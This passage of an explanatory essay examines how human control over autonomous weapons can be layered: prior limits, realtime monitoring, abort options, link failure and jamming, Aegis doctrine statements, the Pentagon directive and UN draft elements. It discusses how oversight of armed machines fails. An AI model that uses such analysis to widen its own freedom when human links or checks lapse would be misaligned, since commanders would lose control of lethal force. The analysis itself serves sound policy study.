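One option is for a person to watch while the drone follows its plan. If civilians appear, the person takes over and decides whether to keep the drone low for a thorough search or send it higher to protect their privacy. This avoids having to predict the civilians' presence, but it requires someone to keep watching. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2020), in *Allocation of Moral Decision-Making in Human-Agent Teams*, warn that an operator with many drones may have too much to follow, while one with too little to do may become drowsy.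 If the operator misses the civilians, the drone in effect makes the choice by staying low.

A person can instead settle it before take-off by forbidding the drone to fly low over civilians. If the drone can recognise people, it can then protect their privacy without a link or a supervisor. But it will also climb away from a lost child that a patrol is looking for, which the person who wrote the rule probably didn't want.

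Several people can also set limits in turn. For the drone, a legal adviser might fix a minimum height over homes, a planner might close off the area around a school, and the officer who briefs the team might add a market that opens that morning. Each can use newer information than the one before. Somebody has to check the limits together, because three sensible restrictions may leave the drone no route.

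Another pattern combines prior limits with a human decision at the last moment. The drone might fly to the edge of a village and wait for an operator to decide how to proceed. Designers must specify whether the operator may waive the earlier limits or only add to them. If the operator may waive them, the rule against low flight is only a default.

Finally, the machine itself can watch for morally sensitive situations and call a person when it finds one. Van der Waa and colleagues describe a version in which the person is on standby and may be doing unrelated work. The machine brings the person up to date, explains what is morally at stake and helps with the decision. The person doesn't have to watch constantly, but can't step in if the machine never calls, and its explanation may bias them. The handover may also take too long.

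The drone could combine these patterns by climbing as soon as it detects people, under a rule set in advance, and then asking an operator whether to go lower. If nobody answers, it stays high, so the operator can deliberate for as long as the battery lasts. The triage experiment gives some support for passing difficult cases to a person, though not under time pressure.

### How early is early enough

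A later TNO paper, *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025), is more cautious about prior control. It ranks five forms of control by how hard they are to design and test, and how hard they make it to hold people responsible. From simplest to most complex, these are realtime control by one person, realtime control by several people, detailed instructions given in advance, goals given in advance, and teamwork in which people and machines coordinate as needed. The paper treats none as superior in every situation, but it calls for a compelling reason to use a more complex form, such as poor communications or a pace too fast for people.

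This seems to conflict with the advice to decide as early as possible. However, in the 2025 ranking, prior control means "set and forget", with no feedback to the person who gave the instructions. A commander can decide early and still keep a link to the machine. The two positions are compatible if people make moral decisions early whenever they can predict the relevant facts, and give up the link only when the mission requires it.

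Prior control also depends on what the 2025 paper calls anticipatory awareness, the ability to imagine the situations a machine may meet, what would matter morally in each, and how the machine would behave. In the paper's example, a person plans a low drone flight over a village along a route that avoids sacred buildings. The person is in control if the village is as expected, but may have lost control if the drone meets a funeral procession and has no instructions for it.

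The rule in the 2023 example would have worked better at the funeral than a route around sacred buildings, which protects only those buildings. A drone barred from flying low over civilians will climb above the mourners even if no planner thought of funerals. Planners can't list every exception, but they can often write the rule in terms of the people it is meant to protect.

An early decision can also have a time limit. The Harpy, an Israeli drone that attacks radars, can spend up to two hours searching for a radar signature its user specified, without human intervention. According to the 2025 paper, the Harpy's designers limited the time so that the user has to predict the situation only two hours ahead, and they didn't design it for unpredictable places such as cities. A longer mission would require a new human decision.

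Van Diggelen and colleagues think the most flexible form of control, teamwork between people and machines, isn't yet feasible. The people and machines could work separately for long periods and coordinate when needed, but people would first have to develop justified trust in the machine. For now, layered command has to rely on simpler arrangements like those for the drone.

### From policy to abort

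The tank mission shows how the layers fit together when the machine is armed. The table gives one possible version, with invented limits.

| Layer | Decision in the tank mission | What this layer may change | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | The ministry permits drones that pick out individual vehicles but not drones that target people | Which weapons and uses it permits, within the law | Still applies |
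| Design and testing | Engineers set how certain the software must be that a vehicle is a tank, and test it | Can rule out uses that policy would allow | The software still works on board |
| Rules of engagement | Senior commanders allow attacks on armour outside towns | Can forbid more than policy does, but not less | Works only if someone has turned it into limits the drone can detect |
| Mission limits | The brigade commander sets a search area and a limit of 40 minutes | Can tighten the rules for this mission | Still works on board |
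| Monitoring | An operator watches and excludes vehicles that look wrong | Can narrow the search, but can't add new types of target | Lost |
| Abort | The operator or the commander cancels the attack | Can only stop it | Lost, unless the drone can stop itself |

In this version, each layer may tighten the limits it receives, but only the people who set a limit, or their superiors, may relax it. An angry or hurried operator therefore can't widen the attack. But the operator also can't follow a tank that drives 200 metres outside the search area without asking the brigade commander, and the tank may escape in the meantime. Van Diggelen and colleagues' account is more flexible, because a later order may redirect the plan as well as make it more precise.

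When the link fails, the bottom two layers stop working, and people need to have decided beforehand what the drones will do. The drones could return, circle until the link comes back, disable themselves, or continue. The best choice depends on how far the mission has gone. If the link fails before the drones have found anything, they might return. If an operator has already confirmed the formation and the drones can still see it, they might continue until the time limit. If they lose sight of it, they shouldn't look for another target.

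An enemy can also jam communications on purpose. This would defeat drones that always turn back when they lose contact, and if drones instead gain more freedom, the enemy can choose when people lose control of them. A sensible compromise is to let drones that lose contact finish what a person has already approved, without widening the range of targets. The 2012 edition of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons similarly required that, if communications failed, semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned craft not choose targets that no operator had selected.

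Designers also have to decide what the machine does when an operator doesn't answer. The operator may have no objection, may still be thinking or may never have received the message. Designers can make the machine treat silence as a refusal, which would have prevented the Modern War Institute's fictional strike. They can also make its permission to attack lapse if a regular signal stops.

### Goalkeeper and Aegis

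Naval air defence has combined prior and realtime control for decades. Van Diggelen and colleagues use the ship defence system Goalkeeper to explain the "moral operational design domain", the set of conditions in which a system, given its design, will operate in a morally acceptable way. For Goalkeeper's autonomous mode, the conditions are open water and fast incoming missiles. For an armed land robot, they might be open battlefields but not cities. If no conditions make a system's use acceptable, its domain is empty, and militaries shouldn't use it.

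The domain has to be decided in advance, but somebody has to check in realtime that the ship is still inside it. Suppose a crew turns on the autonomous mode at sea and then sails towards a port with ferries and helicopters. The system may work as designed and still be outside its domain. A warning tied to the ship's position would help with ports, but not with a rescue helicopter that arrives unexpectedly at sea.

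The Aegis combat system on US Navy cruisers and destroyers lets crews adjust the layers in more detail. The defence analyst Paul Scharre describes it in his 2018 book *Army of None*. Crews set up "doctrine statements", which are rules for how the system should respond to radar contacts that meet criteria such as speed, altitude and course. Some settings leave the decision to fire to a person. In the most automatic setting, Auto-Special, Aegis fires at contacts that meet the criteria unless a person stops it.

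A doctrine statement is therefore a conditional rule that people prepare in advance and activate when the threat justifies it. Its criteria are mostly things a radar can measure. Crews can keep a person in charge of most decisions and reserve the automatic setting for attacks that leave no time for a person to decide, which closely matches the TNO recommendation.

The layers still depend on accurate information, and on people reading it correctly. The captain of the Gettysburg, an Aegis cruiser whose crew shot down an American jet in 2024, decided on the launches, so the fully automatic setting wasn't to blame. But a doctrine statement that relied on the ship's faulty IFF could have led to the same mistake. In 1988 another Aegis cruiser, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigation found that members of the crew reported the airliner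 was descending while the system's data showed it climbing, so the data could have corrected the crew's error.

### The Pentagon's rule to stop or ask

The Pentagon's 2023 directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, makes layering a design requirement. An autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must complete an engagement within the time, area and other relevant constraints its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further operator input before continuing. The 2012 edition had a similar requirement that covered time but not area.

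This clause gives commanders a definite way to limit how far ahead they have to predict, but it doesn't account for changes within the time limit and boundary. If a bus full of evacuees stops next to the tanks after ten minutes, the drones are still within their time and area, so the clause doesn't require them to stop. The other constraints could cover the bus, but only if someone thought to include it and the drones can recognise it.

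A system also needs a communications link to ask an operator, so if an enemy jams the signal, the clause only allows it to stop. Stopping is usually safe for a drone looking for tanks, but if a ship's defence system stops during a missile attack, the crew may die. Under the directive, supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or saturation attacks are also exempt from a senior review that most other autonomous weapons need. The Pentagon's 2026 review of the directive could change any of these provisions.

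### The UN expert group's elements

A UN expert group spent 2024 to 2026 drafting "elements" of a possible international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. It works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. A draft from 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), shows how such rules might divide human control between layers. It includes a ban on using these weapons if people can't anticipate and limit their effects as the law of war requires. It also lists measures that states should take:

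- keep the weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can carry out autonomously
- prevent a weapon from making significant changes to its own mission limits without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission
- make sure that people can deactivate a weapon in time, or that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself

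Most of these measures are prior control. The last allows realtime control but doesn't require it, because a weapon with no link to an operator could satisfy the measure by shutting itself down after an hour. Under the draft, a weapon can still count as autonomous when an operator has set the parameters of its targets, so prior control may make the use of a weapon acceptable without exempting the weapon from the rules.

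The group adopted its final text in September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the text affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, but Russia, the United States and some other states weakened the text. The final version drops references to design and development and to ethical considerations, and it covers only the law of war instead of all international law. Human Rights Watch does not list the limits on time and area among the deletions.

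Removing design and development from the text makes the earliest layer of control less visible, though perhaps not invisible. When the group's chair presented the text, he said it still included measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia's delegate told the same meeting that states should decide the specific forms of human control for themselves. The United States had also wanted flexibility on human judgement, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

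The elements are not binding. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate put on record that they create no new legal obligations.

The convention's Review Conference in November 2026 then gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument. The conference didn't decide whether the instrument will be binding, and the group is to make recommendations on that question, according to Anews. The states chose the word "develop" for the mandate after some delegations objected to "negotiate", Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Before the conference, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and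 the Stop Killer Robots campaign had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty (Human Rights Watch, 2026).

In a working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) calls for a binding instrument to ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature. This restriction would make prior control easier. A house or a lorry becomes a military target only through its use or similar circumstances, which can change in an hour. A tank is military by nature, so people can decide about it earlier with less risk. Some problems would remain, since the tank's crew might surrender or civilians might be standing nearby.

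### When nobody recognises the exception

Layered command depends on the operator or the machine detecting that an earlier decision no longer fits the situation. The operator may be tired or busy, and the machine may have no category for what its sensors pick up. A drone might not distinguish a funeral procession on foot from any other crowd, or one in vehicles from a convoy. If neither the operator nor the machine detects the exception, the earlier instruction stays in force.

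Van Diggelen and colleagues propose looking for exceptions before the machine leaves the laboratory. Designers would write scenarios for missions that go to plan and missions that go wrong. Soldiers, ethicists and representatives of civilians would then look for points where values conflict, ideally while immersed in the scenario.

Their trial with eight soldiers gives this some support. After walking through the virtual mission, the soldiers raised several practical problems. The robot dog's camera was only about 70 centimetres above the ground, so it could miss victims that a standing person would see. It was hard to confirm that a robot in view wasn't hostile, and an enemy who spotted the robot dog would know that more troops were coming. The trial suggests that rehearsal can reveal problems while people still have time to change the limits, but it didn't test whether the soldiers would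 have recognised a moral exception during a real mission.

### When the handover comes too late

A machine that recognises an exception must still alert a person early enough for them to deal with it. Suppose the surveillance drone flies at 15 metres per second and detects people 600 metres ahead, so it will reach them in 40 seconds. The operator takes 10 seconds to notice the alert, 12 to understand the scene and 10 to decide, and the command takes another second to arrive. That leaves 7 seconds. If the operator first has to spend 15 seconds on another drone, the command arrives 8 seconds after the drone has reached the people.

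The most reliable remedy is to have the drone do something harmless while it waits for the operator, though better sensors or a lighter workload would also help. If the drone climbs or hovers when it detects people, the operator no longer has to answer within 40 seconds. An armed drone could keep following a vehicle without firing. This works when delay does little harm, as in most surveillance and many attacks on fixed targets. It doesn't work for defending a ship against an incoming missile, because holding fire may be the worst choice. There, people should decide in advance what the system may shoot at and restrict where it can do so, as with Goalkeeper.

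A good handover also gives the person the reasons behind earlier decisions. Van der Waa and colleagues imagine a surgeon who interrupts a surgical robot to deal with a complication. Treating it could leave the patient with a quality of life that the patient had earlier refused to accept, so the robot reminds the surgeon of that decision and explains how each option would affect the patient. The surgeon still decides, but knows what the patient chose when there was time to think. In the same way, a drone could remind an operator why a planner had banned low flights over a road.

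Van der Waa and colleagues propose this but don't test it. The best available evidence is the firefighting experiment, which suggests that a handover message should include the possible consequences of each option. Since supervisors in that experiment often left sensitive decisions to the robot, a machine should probably also request a decision from the supervisor instead of only offering the chance to make one.

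### When each layer relies on another

How much safety extra checks add depends on whether they fail separately. Suppose three people check a planned attack in turn, and each would catch 80% of mistakes. If their checks are independent, only 0.8% of mistakes get past all three. If they all consult the same outdated database, they may miss the same mistakes, and up to 20% get through. If the checks are independent but each person catches only half the mistakes because they trust the other two, 12.5% get through. That is less than the 20% that one careful person would miss, but about 16 times the 0.8% the planners expected.

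The Minab strike closely resembled the case in which the layers share a database. One remedy is to give at least one layer its own source of information, such as recent images for the military lawyer or a second way for a ship's crew to identify aircraft. This would help much more than adding a fourth person who looks at the same screen.

People at the same layer can also rely on each other too much. The 2025 TNO paper uses the example of the Reaper, a remotely controlled armed drone. Its pilot and sensor operator sit together at a ground station, and the team often includes a mission coordinator and an intelligence analyst. Each may understand only part of the situation, provided that they share what they know and together understand all of it. This sharing failed in the Gettysburg's strike group.

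Mission limits also depend, less obviously, on the software staying the same. A brigade commander might set a search area on the basis of tests that showed the software rarely mistakes tractors for tanks. If engineers then change the software, that search area may no longer be safe. Just Security therefore makes commanders responsible for overseeing updates and continued testing, and for a new legal review where necessary if a system has changed substantially. The UN draft has a similar provision for changes that significantly affect how a weapon selects and attacks targets. After an update, a commander should also have to approve existing mission limits again before they are used, because a legal review of the software won't show whether a particular search area is still suitable.

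### Responsibility across the layers

Layered command spreads decisions across many people, which makes the problem of many hands worse. The 2025 TNO paper points out that it gets harder to hold someone responsible as the number and variety of people in control grow. Indirect forms of control, such as setting a goal, also make responsibility easier to evade.

Suppose a drone in the tank mission destroys a tractor and kills the farmer. The engineers may have tested the software only in winter, when no tractors were around. The brigade commander may have drawn the search area across farmland, and the operator may have seen the tractor and assumed that the software would reject it. Each of them could say that someone else was supposed to prevent the mistake.

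Certification doesn't settle the matter either. The 2025 paper discusses *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film about fictional small drones that find and kill people by recognising their faces. An operator who couldn't predict what such a drone would do might trust the manufacturer and the agency that certified it. Van Diggelen and colleagues argue that nobody would then have made the moral decision, because the operator would have left it to the manufacturer and the agency, which were too far from the event to know the circumstances.

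Just Security argues that states must specify who makes each judgement, when and where. It says operators have in some ways the least control of anyone involved, so earlier layers should make up for their limits. Under the UN draft, states and individuals would remain responsible throughout a weapon's life, and states would have to investigate possible violations of the law of war.

For the tank mission, a useful record would name the person who made each decision, what they knew, and what they expected from the other layers. For instance, it would show that the engineers had reported a lack of summer tests, and whether that warning reached the commander. One person also needs to be responsible for checking that the layers fit together. The commander who authorises the launch is the natural choice, because they can see all the earlier limits and still refuse. Blaming the commander for a hidden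 software fault would be unfair, but if the test report included a warning about tractors, it would be reasonable to ask why the search area included farmland.

There is little direct evidence that such records make people more careful, but the Navy's investigation of the Gettysburg shows that they can help distinguish one person's mistake from failures at other levels. The records don't guarantee public accountability, because a force can keep parts of them secret, as the Navy did.
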